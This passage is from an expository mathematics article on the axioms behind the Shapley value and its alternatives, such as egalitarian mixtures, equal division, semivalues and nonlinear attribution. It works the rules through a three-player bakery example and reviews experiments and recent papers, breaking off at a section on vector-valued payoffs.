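If all the $\varepsilon_t$ equal the same number $\varepsilon$, the rule is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Sh}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{ED}$. For $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, these mixtures are the egalitarian Shapley values, which Joosten introduced in 1996. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the bakery's income splits into (6.5, 3.5, 2).

Feys proved in May 2026 that the efficient, symmetric, linear rules correspond one-to-one to lists $(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{n-1})$, so the mixtures form the diagonal of an $(n-1)$-dimensional space. To prove that the outsider's share depends only on coalition size, Feys permutes the players, which amounts to using Shapley's stronger symmetry axiom. The argument with $u_T+u_{T'}$ shows that the weaker modern axiom is enough.

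Feys also measured how well the mixtures approximate other rules. The squared distance between two rules is the sum of the squared differences between their shares, over all players and all unanimity games. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the Shapley value to another rule is the sum of two squared distances, one along the line of mixtures and one at right angles to it. The figures for four players are as follows.

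| Rule | $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\varepsilon_3$ | Squared distance from the Shapley value | Part of it along the line of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity value | 0.64, 0.72, 0.75 | 2.19 | 99.6% |
| Equal surplus division | 0, 1, 1 | 1.83 | 38% |
| Banzhaf value | not efficient | 0.15 | 1% |

The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994, works like the Shapley value except that a joining player receives the average of what all the coalition's members contribute to it. Its three numbers are nearly equal, so it is almost a mixture, with $\varepsilon$ about 0.67. Equal surplus division first gives each player $v(i)$, the payoff that player earns alone, and splits the rest of $v(N)$ equally. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions with the same weight on every coalition. It is by far the closest of the three to the Shapley value, and its 1% means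 that almost none of the small difference comes from equal division, since the Banzhaf value also gives null players nothing. As the number of players grows, the percentage tends to 100 for the solidarity value and equal surplus division, and to 50 for the Banzhaf value.

The list of $\varepsilon_t$ depends only on the rule, but the percentages also depend on how one measures games. Feys shows that the percentages are the same for every basis of games that is orthonormal when games are measured by their dividends. Measuring games by their payoffs is just as natural. The basis is then the games $e_S$, which pay 1 to the coalition $S$ and 0 to all others. In this case, the figure for equal surplus division with four players is 1/55, or about 2%, and the nearest mixture has $\varepsilon=-\tfrac15$.

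### Weaker axioms about null players

Getting a single rule, or at least a smaller family, requires another condition on players who contribute little. The most direct is Feys's $\varepsilon$-dummy axiom, which gives a null player $\varepsilon\,v(N)/n$, a fixed fraction of the average share. A player outside $T$ then gets $\varepsilon/n$ in $u_T$ whatever the size of $T$, so every $\varepsilon_t$ equals $\varepsilon$ and only the mixture with that $\varepsilon$ remains. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is Shapley's theorem. The axiom does little to explain the choice of $\varepsilon$, though, because its statement already fixes the value.

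Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, avoid this with a condition that contains no number. Let $w$ and $u$ be two games in which player $i$ is null and which have the same total payoff, $w(N)=u(N)$. Null player neutrality requires that adding $w$ to any game $v$ gives player $i$ the same share as adding $u$:

$$\varphi_i(v+w)=\varphi_i(v+u).$$

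For a linear rule, this means that a null player's share depends only on the total to be divided. The rule that gave (5, 5, 2) violates this, because it gives player 3 a share of 2 in $6u_1$ and nothing in $6u_{12}$, although player 3 is null in both games and the total is 6 in both. With at least three players, the axiom forces all the $\varepsilon_t$ to be equal. To show that $\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon_{t+1}$ for $t+1<n$, take a coalition of each size, one inside the other, and a player outside both. Efficiency, linearity, symmetry and null player neutrality therefore characterise the rules $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Sh}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{ED}$ for all real $\varepsilon$.

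Linearity cannot be weakened to additivity here, although it can in Shapley's theorem. Neutrality allows an outsider a nonzero share in $cu_T$, so the share can be $f(c)$, where $f$ is additive but not linear. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues construct such a rule that satisfies the other axioms and gives outsiders the same amount in $u_T$ as in $\sqrt2\,u_T$.

Some of the mixtures are hard to defend. With $\varepsilon=2$ the bakery's shares are $(-1,5,8)$, so the baker has to pay 1 and player 3 gets the most. If a null player may never get a negative share when $v(N)$ is at least zero, then $\varepsilon$ cannot be negative. *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (van den Brink, Funaki and Ju, 2013) derives both a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 from one axiom, weak monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if neither $v(N)$ nor any of the player's marginal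 contributions falls. The egalitarian Shapley values, with $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, are the only rules that satisfy this axiom along with efficiency, linearity and Shapley's version of symmetry.

Player 3 contributes nothing in either of the unanimity games $u_1$ and $u_{12}$, and the total is 1 in both, so weak monotonicity applies in both directions and gives player 3 the same share in each. Comparing $u_1$ with the game that pays nothing to anyone shows that an outsider's share is at least zero. Weak monotonicity and symmetry imply that player 1, who contributes more than the others in $u_1$, gets at least as much as they do, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.

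The null player axiom then removes every mixture except the Shapley value. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) derives the Shapley value without linearity, from symmetry, efficiency, weak monotonicity and the null player axiom.

### Nullifying players

Instead of weakening the null player axiom, one can replace it with the nullifying player axiom. Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, calls a player nullifying if every coalition that contains the player has payoff zero. A null player, by contrast, leaves the payoff of any coalition it joins unchanged. The nullifying player axiom gives a nullifying player a share of zero. Together with efficiency, symmetry and additivity, it characterises equal division.

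The proof has the same structure as Shapley's, with the games $e_S$ in place of the unanimity games. Every game $v$ is the sum of the games $v(S)\,e_S$. Take one of these with $S\neq N$. Only $S$ can have a nonzero payoff, so each player outside $S$ is nullifying and gets zero. The members of $S$ are interchangeable and the payoff of $N$ is zero, so they get zero as well. That leaves $v(N)\,e_N$, in which all players are interchangeable and get $v(N)/n$ each.

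Van den Brink and Funaki (2025) use this connection to organise the subject in *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution*. Shapley's proof relies heavily on the unanimity games, and similar axioms with another basis give equal division or rules that combine features of equal division and the Shapley value. The substantive choice is which players the axiom requires to receive zero, since the basis is only a tool in the proof.

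*Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) adds a case between the two. A coalition that includes a dummifying player earns exactly the sum of what its members would earn alone. If such a player must get their own $v(i)$, equal surplus division is the only rule that also satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency. In the bakery, each of these rules corresponds to a different choice of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$.

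| Rule | $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2$ | Bakery shares | Condition added to efficiency, symmetry and linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0, 0 | (9, 3, 0) | a null player gets zero |
| Equal surplus division | 0, 1 | (8, 2, 2) | a dummifying player gets $v(i)$ |
| Half-and-half mixture | ½, ½ | (6.5, 3.5, 2) | a null player gets half the average share |
| Equal division | 1, 1 | (4, 4, 4) | a nullifying player gets zero |

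### Should a player who adds nothing be paid?

If player $i$ is null, the others can earn $v(N)$ without $i$, so any positive share for $i$ leaves them with less than they could earn together. Under equal division, the baker and the driver get 8 between them but could earn 12 without player 3. Shapley interpreted the value as the worth of being about to play a position in the game, and on that reading a player whom nobody needs has nothing to bargain with.

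The argument is good for null players, but it does not support the Shapley value in general. In Narahari's 300 game, players 1 and 2 can earn 300 as a pair, but their Shapley shares are 200 and 50, a total of only 250. Anyone who rejects equal division because a group could do better alone must also reject the Shapley value in that game.

Paying null players also makes the other players' shares depend on who counts as a player. The half-and-half mixture would give the baker 7.5 and the driver 4.5 without player 3, but 6.5 and 3.5 with player 3 present. Under equal division, the baker and the driver would each fall from 6 to 4, and a second null player would reduce them to 3. The other players' Shapley values do not change when null players enter or leave.

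The objection to the null player axiom is ethical. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues point out that it makes productive contribution the only ground for a claim on the common income. This conflicts with John Rawls's view that the claims of the worst-off should not depend on their output, and with needs-based theories of justice such as those Amartya Sen discussed. Applied to a national economy, the axiom would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. Feys interprets the $\varepsilon$-dummy axiom in similar terms, as a guaranteed minimum.

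These are reasons for paying some people who contribute nothing, but it is less clear that they are reasons for a different rule. A rule depends only on the payoffs $v(S)$, which carry no information about need. The mixture pays player 3 a share of 2 whether player 3 is destitute or rich. If the total is a cost, so that $v(N)$ is negative, the same rule makes a null player pay part of it. A society that wants to provide for people in need could divide income by the Shapley value and then tax it, using information that the game leaves out.

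Player 3 can also be paid for reasons other than generosity. Van den Brink and colleagues note that the mixture is itself the Shapley value of a modified game, in which every coalition except $N$ keeps only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its payoff. For example, the baker and the driver might lose half their income if player 3 did not take part, perhaps because a licence requires all three signatures. They would then earn 6 without player 3 and 12 with player 3, so player 3 is no longer null, and the Shapley value of the modified game is (6.5, 3.5, 2). Van den Brink and colleagues also describe a bidding game whose equilibrium payoffs are the egalitarian Shapley values. These payoffs are more equal when the negotiations are more likely to break down.

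### How people divide the money

People's judgements of fairness may not follow the null player axiom. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (De Clippel and Rozen, 2020) reports an experiment in which people with no stake in the outcome split money among three recipients after seeing what each group of recipients could earn. The recipients had built up baskets of fictitious goods through a quiz, and a group's value depended on its combined baskets. On average, the choices agreed with symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null player axiom. A mixture with about 37% of its weight on the Shapley value fitted the average choices with an $R^2$ above 97%. The results were much the same when chance, rather than the quiz, determined the baskets.

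In another version of the experiment, the recipients were imaginary musicians. The trio could earn 900 dollars, the three duos could earn 800, 600 and 400, and a soloist could earn nothing. The Shapley value of this game is (400, 300, 200). The weight on the Shapley value was about 1.5 times as large as before, or roughly 55%, which would give the musicians about 355, 300 and 245 dollars.

The good fit is less informative than it looks, because no recipient could earn anything alone in these games. All the one-player dividends are therefore zero, and $\varepsilon_1$ has no effect on the shares. With three players only $\varepsilon_2$ remains, so every efficient, symmetric and linear rule coincides with some mixture. Equal surplus division becomes equal division, and the solidarity value becomes a mixture with one third of its weight on the Shapley value, close to the measured 37%. The experiment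 shows that people pay null players, but it cannot distinguish among the rules that pay them.

D'Eon and Larson varied the payoffs of single players. In two online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after the removal of careless answers, people divided 60 units of gold among three players of a video game. In the first experiment, equal division was the most common answer. Many other answers were the Shapley value itself, or lay half as far or twice as far from equal division in the same direction. In one game of the second experiment, the first player could earn 2 alone and the others nothing, while the pairs could earn 40, 10 and 12. The Shapley value is (25, 25, 10), which gives the first two players the same amount, but most answers in this game and five others like it lay between equal division and giving everything to the first player. In only three games of the second experiment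 did people depart from equal division in the same direction as the Shapley value, and all three had a null player.

Participants gave much more weight to what a player could earn alone than the Shapley value does, and d'Eon and Larson conclude that egalitarian Shapley values model the participants' choices poorly. The participants violated additivity as well as the null player axiom, so no other values of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ would describe their choices.

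## What happens without symmetry, efficiency or additivity

Equal division satisfies every axiom except the null player axiom. For each of the other three axioms, there is also a rule that violates only that one, so none of the four follows from the rest. The table compares these rules in the bakery and in Narahari's 300 game, where player 1 can obtain 300 with either of the other two players.

| Rule | Bakery | 300 game | Axiom it violates |
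|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (9, 3, 0) | (200, 50, 50) | none |
| Equal division | (4, 4, 4) | (100, 100, 100) | null player |
| Payment along the order 1, 2, 3 | (6, 6, 0) | (0, 300, 0) | symmetry |
| Banzhaf value | (9, 3, 0) | (225, 75, 75) | efficiency |
| Equal split among non-null players | (6, 6, 0) | (100, 100, 100) | additivity |

### Without symmetry

One rule has the players join in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and gives each player what they add on arrival. In the bakery, the baker gets 6, the driver gets 6 and player 3 gets nothing. The rule is efficient and linear, and it gives null players zero. But it isn't symmetric, because players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in $u_{12}$ and player 2, who arrives second, gets everything.

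Averages of such rules also satisfy the other three axioms. Such an average gives each order $\pi$ a probability $p(\pi)$ and pays each player their expected marginal contribution. It is called a random-order value, and the Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely. In the bakery, the shares are $(12-6q,\;6q,\;0)$, where $q$ is the probability that the baker arrives before the driver.

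*Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) examines what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. One of its theorems is that the random-order values are the only rules that satisfy linearity, efficiency, the null player axiom and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that nobody gets a negative share in a game where adding members never lowers a coalition's payoff.

Monotonicity is necessary here, because without it a linear rule could split each unanimity game among its members in any proportions. Suppose a rule gives $u_{12}$ and $u_{13}$ entirely to player 1 and splits $u_{123}$ equally between players 2 and 3. The 300 game is $300u_{12}+300u_{13}-300u_{123}$, so its shares are $(600,-150,-150)$. Players 2 and 3 would each have to pay 150, although neither of them ever lowers a coalition's payoff.

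Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, reach the same rules by a geometric argument. They require a player's share in a monotone game to lie between the player's smallest and largest marginal contributions. The efficient linear rules that meet this condition form a bounded convex set. Clark and Montgomery-Smith show that its corners are the $n!$ rules that give each player their marginal contribution in one fixed order of the players. By the Krein–Milman theorem, every rule in the set is a weighted average of these corners, and is therefore a random-order value.

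Different probabilities of the orders can produce the same rule. With four players there are 24 orders, so $p$ has 23 free numbers. An efficient linear rule that gives null players nothing has only 17, because it has $|T|-1$ free shares for each $u_T$. Some unequal probabilities therefore also produce the Shapley value.

Shapley's doctoral thesis, also from 1953, contains a simpler family without symmetry, the weighted Shapley values. Each player $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and the members of a coalition share its dividend in proportion to their weights (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2022). If the baker has weight 2 and the driver weight 1, the baker gets $6+4=10$ and the driver gets 2. These rules are also random-order values, with the order generated from the end. The last player is drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights, then the second-to-last is drawn the same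 way from the remaining players, and so on. *On weighted Shapley values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) extends the family to weights of zero by sorting the players into ranked classes. Only the members of $T$ in the highest class represented in $T$ share its dividend. If each class has one player, each player gets their marginal contribution in a single fixed order.

One reason to treat interchangeable players differently is that one may have copied the other, as in an example from *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Player 1 develops something worth 10, player 2 copies it, and the two versions together are still worth 10. The players are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them 5 each. Paying each player their marginal contribution in the order 1, 2 gives all 10 to the originator. Giving the originator a larger weight would instead reduce their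 payoff, because the game is $10u_1+10u_2-10u_{12}$ and a heavier player bears more of the negative dividend. With weights 2 and 1, the originator would get only 3.33.

Lee and colleagues also allow for conflicting claims to priority. People may prefer one chatbot to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so that no order respects every preference. If the players' weights are equal, their rule gives each order a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta V}$, where $V$ is the total strength of the claims that the order violates and $\beta$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. Such rules need information beyond $v$. In the copier's game, the payoffs are the same whichever player did the copying, so $v$ alone does not identify the originator.

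### Without efficiency

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition of the other players the same weight:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

In $u_{123}$ the Banzhaf value gives each player 1/4 instead of 1/3, which leaves 1/4 of the payoff unallocated. In the 300 game the Banzhaf shares add up to 375, more than there is to divide. In the bakery they equal the Shapley shares, because only coalitions of one or two players have nonzero dividends and both rules halve the dividend of a pair.

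Rescaling the Banzhaf shares so that they add up to $v(N)$ restores efficiency but breaks additivity. In each unanimity game the rescaled shares equal the Shapley shares, so additivity would require $(200,50,50)$ in the 300 game. But rescaling the Banzhaf shares $(225,75,75)$ gives $(180,60,60)$.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, dropped efficiency and found all the rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and a projection axiom. The projection axiom requires that if every coalition earns exactly the sum of what its members earn alone, each player gets what they earn alone. Without an axiom of this kind, a rule that doubles every Shapley share would also satisfy the other three. They call the rules that satisfy all four axioms semivalues. On a fixed set of $n$ players, a semivalue gives each player a weighted average of their marginal contributions,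 with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition they join.

If the rule must also work for every finite set of players drawn from an infinite population, the weight of a coalition of size $s$ must have the form

$$p_s=\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,d\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and each $\xi$ gives a different semivalue. To compute a player's share, draw a number $t$ from $\xi$, let each of the other players join independently with probability $t$, and take the player's expected marginal contribution to the coalition that forms. For the Banzhaf value, $t$ is always $\tfrac12$. For the Shapley value, $t$ is uniformly distributed.

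This description gives a short proof that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. A member of $T$ adds 1 in $u_T$ exactly when all the other members have joined, so its share is the average of $t^{|T|-1}$. Efficiency requires this average to be $1/|T|$ for every size of $T$. These are the moments of the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, and moments determine a distribution on a bounded interval, so $t$ must be uniform.

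Dropping symmetry as well as efficiency leads to the probabilistic values. Each player has their own probability distribution over the coalitions of the other players and receives their expected marginal contribution under that distribution. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of these values in machine learning, where the players may be training examples or input features.

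Whether efficiency is a natural demand depends on what the shares are for. Dubey and colleagues argue that it is natural in fair division, but that a value can also describe the prospects of playing different roles in a game. The Banzhaf value, for example, measures how often a voter is decisive if all the others vote at random, and the voters' figures need not add up to 1. Additivity, by contrast, suits valuing prospects better than dividing a fixed sum.

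### Without additivity

The rule that divides $v(N)$ equally among the players who are not null is efficient and gives null players nothing. It is symmetric because, if one of two interchangeable players is null, so is the other. It is not additive, because it splits the bakery's income into (6, 6, 0) but gives (6, 0, 0) in $6u_1$ and (3, 3, 0) in $6u_{12}$, which add up to (9, 3, 0).

This rule is crude. If player 3 added one cent to the full group's income, player 3 would no longer be null and would get a third of everything. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is a more carefully designed rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom but not additivity. A coalition's shortfall is the amount by which its payoff exceeds what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In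 the 300 game it gives everything to player 1, because under any other division player 1 and one of the others could do better as a pair.

Additivity is therefore the axiom that excludes the nucleolus, and critics regard it as a mathematical convenience more than a requirement of fairness. Basteck and Huettner, in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call it a desirable technical property with less normative appeal than the other axioms. An arbitrator might want to compensate someone who did badly in one venture with a larger share of another, and an additive rule cannot do this. The argument for additivity is that it makes payoffs the same whether ventures are counted as one game or several. Under the equal split among non-null players, which is not additive, the baker gets 9 if the bakery counts baking and delivery as two separate games but 6 if it counts them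 as one, so the baker and the driver would disagree about how to keep the accounts.

Several theorems avoid this dispute by deriving the Shapley value from axioms that do not mention sums of games.

### Young's theorem

*Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) uses an axiom called strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if a game changes so that none of the player's marginal contributions falls. Weak monotonicity, which led to the egalitarian Shapley values, requires this only when $v(N)$ does not fall either. Applied in both directions, strong monotonicity implies a weaker condition called marginality, which requires that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games get the same share in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

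The proof uses the dividends $d_T$, the coefficients in $v=\sum_T d_Tu_T$. Player $i$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is the total dividend of the coalitions that contain $i$ and otherwise only members of $S$. Changing $d_T$ therefore does not affect the marginal contributions of players outside $T$. We show by induction on the number $k$ of non-zero dividends that any rule $\varphi$ satisfying the three axioms equals the Shapley value $\mathrm{Sh}$.

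If $k=0$, every coalition has payoff zero. All players are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and the shares add up to zero. Each player therefore gets zero, as under the Shapley value.

Now suppose that $v$ has $k\geq 1$ non-zero dividends and that $\varphi$ equals the Shapley value in every game with fewer. Let $R$ be the set of players who belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend.

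- Take a player $i$ outside $R$. Some coalition $T$ with $d_T\neq 0$ does not contain $i$. The game $w=v-d_Tu_T$ has $k-1$ non-zero dividends, and $i$ has the same marginal contributions in $w$ as in $v$. By marginality and the induction hypothesis, $\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_i(w)=\mathrm{Sh}_i(w)$. The Shapley value also satisfies marginality, so $\mathrm{Sh}_i(w)=\mathrm{Sh}_i(v)$.
- Any two players in $R$ are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks one of them contains no coalition with a non-zero dividend and earns nothing. By symmetry, the members of $R$ get equal shares. By efficiency, these shares add up to $v(N)$ minus the shares of the players outside $R$. The same is true of the Shapley value, and the two rules agree outside $R$, so they agree inside $R$ too.

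This completes the induction. For the bakery, $v=6u_1+6u_{12}$ and $R$ contains only the baker. The driver has the same marginal contributions in $v$ as in $6u_{12}$, where the baker and the driver get 3 each, so the driver also gets 3 in $v$. Player 3 gets nothing, and the baker gets the remaining 9.

Young had already proved the theorem for superadditive games in a working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982). Removing a positive dividend from a superadditive game can leave a game that is not superadditive, so Young wrote each game as a symmetric game minus positive multiples of unanimity games and did the induction on the number of multiples.

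Marginality is closer to additivity than it looks. *A decomposition of the space of TU-games using addition and transfer invariance* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2013) shows that marginality is equivalent to requiring that adding a game in which player $i$ is null does not change $i$'s share. Additivity and the null player axiom together imply this condition. Young's theorem therefore assumes only the part of additivity that concerns null players, and the rest follows once efficiency and symmetry are also assumed.

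Without symmetry, marginality and efficiency do not imply additivity. Consider a rule that gives the first 5 of every positive dividend to the lowest-numbered member of the coalition and splits the rest equally among all the members. It splits negative dividends equally. Each player's share depends only on the dividends of coalitions that contain the player, so the rule satisfies marginality, and it is also efficient. But it is not additive, because doubling a game need not double the shares. Players 1 and 2 get 5.5 and 0.5 in $6u_{12}$, but 8.5 and 3.5 in $12u_{12}$.

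One can also object that marginality is unfair. Suppose that the baker loses 6 a day when working alone and breaks even with the driver's help. The driver still adds 6 to any group that includes the baker, so marginality still requires that the driver get 3. The total is now zero, so the baker has to pay the driver out of savings. Basteck and Huettner argue more generally that marginality disconnects a player's share from everything the other players do, and they are wary of insisting on it when the total payoff changes dramatically.

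### Removing players

In 1980 the economist Roger Myerson proposed an axiom called balanced contributions, which compares a game with the smaller games that remain when a player leaves. The amount that $i$ loses if $j$ leaves must equal the amount that $j$ loses if $i$ leaves:

$$\varphi_i(N)-\varphi_i(N\setminus\{j\})=\varphi_j(N)-\varphi_j(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Here $\varphi_i(S)$ is player $i$'s share when only the members of $S$ take part. Together with efficiency for every set of players, this axiom determines the Shapley value. Rearranging the equation gives the difference between the shares of $i$ and $j$ in terms of shares in games with one player fewer. If those shares are known, so are all the differences, and efficiency gives the total.

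In the bakery, the baker alone gets 6 and the driver alone gets 0. When the two work together, their shares differ by 6 and add up to 12, so the baker gets 9 and the driver gets 3. When player 3 joins them, the baker's share exceeds player 3's by $9-0$ and the driver's exceeds it by $3-0$. The total is still 12, so player 3 gets 0 and the others still get 9 and 3.

The Shapley value satisfies the axiom because, when $j$ leaves, $i$ loses $d_T/|T|$ for every coalition $T$ that contains both players, and $j$ loses the same amount when $i$ leaves. The theorem does not assume symmetry, additivity or the null player axiom, but it requires the rule to cover games with fewer players and the two players in every pair to lose the same amount when the other leaves.

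Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell compressed the same idea into a single number in 1989. They asked for a function $P$, the potential, that assigns a number to every set of players, with $P(\emptyset)=0$. A player's share is the amount by which the player's presence raises the potential, $P(N)-P(N\setminus\{i\})$, and these shares must add up to $v(N)$. Summing over the players and solving for $P(N)$ gives

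$$P(N)=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[v(N)+\sum_{i\in N}P(N\setminus\{i\})\Bigr].$$

This equation determines $P$ from the smallest sets upwards, so only one potential exists. In terms of dividends, $P(N)=\sum_T d_T/|T|$, and the shares are the Shapley value. In the bakery, the potential is 6 for the baker alone, $(12+6+0)/2=9$ for the baker and the driver, 6 for the baker and player 3, and 0 for the driver and player 3. The full group has potential $(12+9+6+0)/3=9$. The shares are $9-0=9$ for the baker, $9-6=3$ for the driver and $9-9=0$ for player 3.

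The potential is also the expected total payoff when the players split into groups at random. The players arrive one at a time, and the $k$th player starts a new group with probability $1/k$ and otherwise joins the group of a randomly chosen earlier player. The baker and the driver work separately with probability ½, earning 6 in total, and together with probability ½, earning 12, so the potential is 9. *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value* uses this description to extend the potential to games with externalities, in which a coalition's payoff also depends on how the other players group themselves.

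### Immunity to manipulation

Basteck and Huettner replace additivity with two conditions about groups that try to raise their joint share by misrepresenting the game.

Reallocation-proofness requires that a coalition $M$ cannot raise its total share by misreporting how much its subcoalitions earn. The misreport must not change the payoff of $M$ itself or the amount that outsiders add to any part of $M$. In the bakery, suppose the baker and player 3 pretend that player 3 earns the 6 that the baker earns alone. Their joint payoff is still 6, and the driver still adds 6 to any group with the baker. The game becomes $6u_3+6u_{12}$, and its Shapley value is (3, 3, 6), so the baker and player 3 still get 9 between them. The equal split among non-null players is not reallocation-proof. It gives the pair 6 in the true game and 8 in the false one, because player 3 now counts as a contributor.

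The second condition is weak coalitional monotonicity. If one coalition's payoff falls and all others stay the same, the total share of its members must not rise, so a group cannot profit by underperforming or hiding what it can earn. With at least three players, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both conditions along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. The result holds on all games and on superadditive games. It fails for two players because efficiency then implies reallocation-proofness.

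The nucleolus satisfies every condition in the theorem except reallocation-proofness. Basteck and Huettner use this to contrast it with the Shapley value. The nucleolus protects against groups leaving, provided there is a division that no group would want to leave, while the Shapley value protects against groups that stay and misreport what they can do.

Among efficient rules, reallocation-proofness is equivalent to a weaker form of Young's marginality, in which a player's share may depend on $v(N)$ as well as on the player's own marginal contributions. Equal division satisfies this version, so the null player axiom is still needed. Doubling the Shapley value and subtracting equal division gives another rule that satisfies all the other axioms. In the bakery, its payoffs are (14, 2, −4), so player 3 loses 4 even though player 3 contributes nothing.

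The protection has limits. Basteck and Huettner describe a company that credits its sales to search, display and email advertising. Suppose that the managers of search and email credit 12 more conversions to email on its own, but leave the figure for email and display together unchanged. Display now seems to add 12 fewer conversions when it joins email alone, which happens in one of the six joining orders. Display therefore loses 2, and search and email together gain 2. With at least three players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that also resists this kind of manipulation.

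### A case against linearity

Each of these theorems derives linearity from other assumptions, so critics who think linearity is harmful must also reject at least one of those assumptions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue against linearity in machine learning, where the players are often a model's input features and researchers want to rank them by usefulness.

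The argument concerns the null space of the Shapley value, the set of games in which every player's share is zero. Adding such a game to any other game leaves that game's shares unchanged. Games on $n$ players form a space of dimension $2^n-1$, and a list of shares has $n$ entries, so the null space has dimension $2^n-1-n$. This is 4 for three players and 1,013 for ten.

One game in the null space assigns 1 to every coalition that contains exactly one of players 1 and 2, and 0 to every other coalition. The first of the two to arrive adds 1 and the second takes it away, so each contributes zero on average. Adding 100 times this game to the bakery leaves the Shapley value at (9, 3, 0), although the baker now earns 106 alone and the driver 100 alone, and together they still earn only 12.

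Li and colleagues score a ranking by adding the players one at a time from the top and summing the payoffs of the coalitions formed along the way. They call this total the inclusion AUC (area under the curve), and a better ranking has a higher total. They prove that with three or more players, the possible rankings fall into at least two classes such that, for any game and any class, adding some game from the null space puts every best ranking in that class. Adding it doesn't change the Shapley value, so the Shapley value can't be used to determine which class contains the best rankings.

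Li and colleagues also used random search to find two four-player games in which ranking the players by the Shapley value gives the highest possible total. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, and its total of −30 is the lowest of all 24 rankings. The highest total is 0, from the ranking 4, 2, 1, 3.

Linearity explains only part of this. Any continuous rule that assigns $n$ numbers to every game must give some different games the same numbers, because the space of games has more than $n$ dimensions. If the rule is also linear, a change that leaves the numbers the same in one game leaves them the same in every game. The four-player example is about ranking, and a division of money need not show the best order in which to hire people.

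Li and colleagues instead propose fitting $b+\sum_{i\in S}x_i$ to $v(S)$ over all coalitions $S$, where $b$ is a constant and $x_i$ is player $i$'s score. The fit minimizes the sum of the $p$th powers of the absolute errors or, for $p=\infty$, the largest absolute error. If several sets of scores fit equally well, the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. For every $p$ above 1, including $\infty$, the scores satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and monotonicity. With more than two players, the method is linear only for $p=2$, where it gives the Banzhaf value. For $p=1$ it violates a stronger version of the null player axiom.

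In the bakery, every $p$ above 1 gives (9, 3, 0), because player 3 is null and these fits all give the same scores when there are only two players. In the 300 game, $p=2$ gives the Banzhaf scores (225, 75, 75) and $p=\infty$ gives (200, 100, 100). The $p=\infty$ scores are not additive, because the scores in $300u_{12}$, $300u_{13}$ and $-300u_{123}$ sum to (200, 50, 50).

Li and colleagues compared six nonlinear methods with 11 linear ones on 12 data sets. For each data set, they trained a small model made of decision trees. The payoff of a set of features was the model's average prediction when only those features were known. They averaged the ranking scores over 100 inputs. Five of the nonlinear methods were the fits with different values of $p$, and the sixth was the egalitarian least core, an efficient relative of the nucleolus. The linear methods were the Banzhaf value and ten other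 semivalues, including the Shapley value.

The best nonlinear method beat the best linear one on 10 of the 12 data sets. The margin was large on a letter-recognition task (2.59 against 1.85) and negligible on a credit data set (3.38 against 3.37). Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results makes both sides look better than they are, so a single method is more informative. The fit with $p=5$ beat all 11 linear methods on 8 data sets. It also beat the Banzhaf value on 11 data sets, which is the clearest evidence that nonlinearity itself helps, because the two methods differ only in $p$.

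The experiments support using nonlinear scores to rank features, but they do not provide a rule for dividing a payoff. The fitted scores are not efficient. In the 300 game, for example, the scores for $p=\infty$ add up to 400. The egalitarian least core is efficient and satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except linearity, but it had the highest score on only two of the 12 data sets.

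## Payoffs that are vectors

So far every payoff has been a number, but a group often produces several things at once. Suppose that player 3 of the bakery, who adds nothing to anyone's income, collects unsold bread for a food bank. Together the baker and player 3 donate 6 loaves a day, and neither donates any without the other. Each coalition's payoff is now a pair, income and loaves, and the game is

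$$v=(6,0)\,u_1+(6,0)\,u_{12}+(0,6)\,u_{13}.$$

The three players together produce $(12,6)$.

An obvious way to divide this is to apply the Shapley value to the income and the loaves separately, which gives player 3 half the credit for the loaves and none of the income. Another rule might give player 3 some of the income as credit for the loaves. Do the four axioms allow such a rule?

### The proof without coordinates

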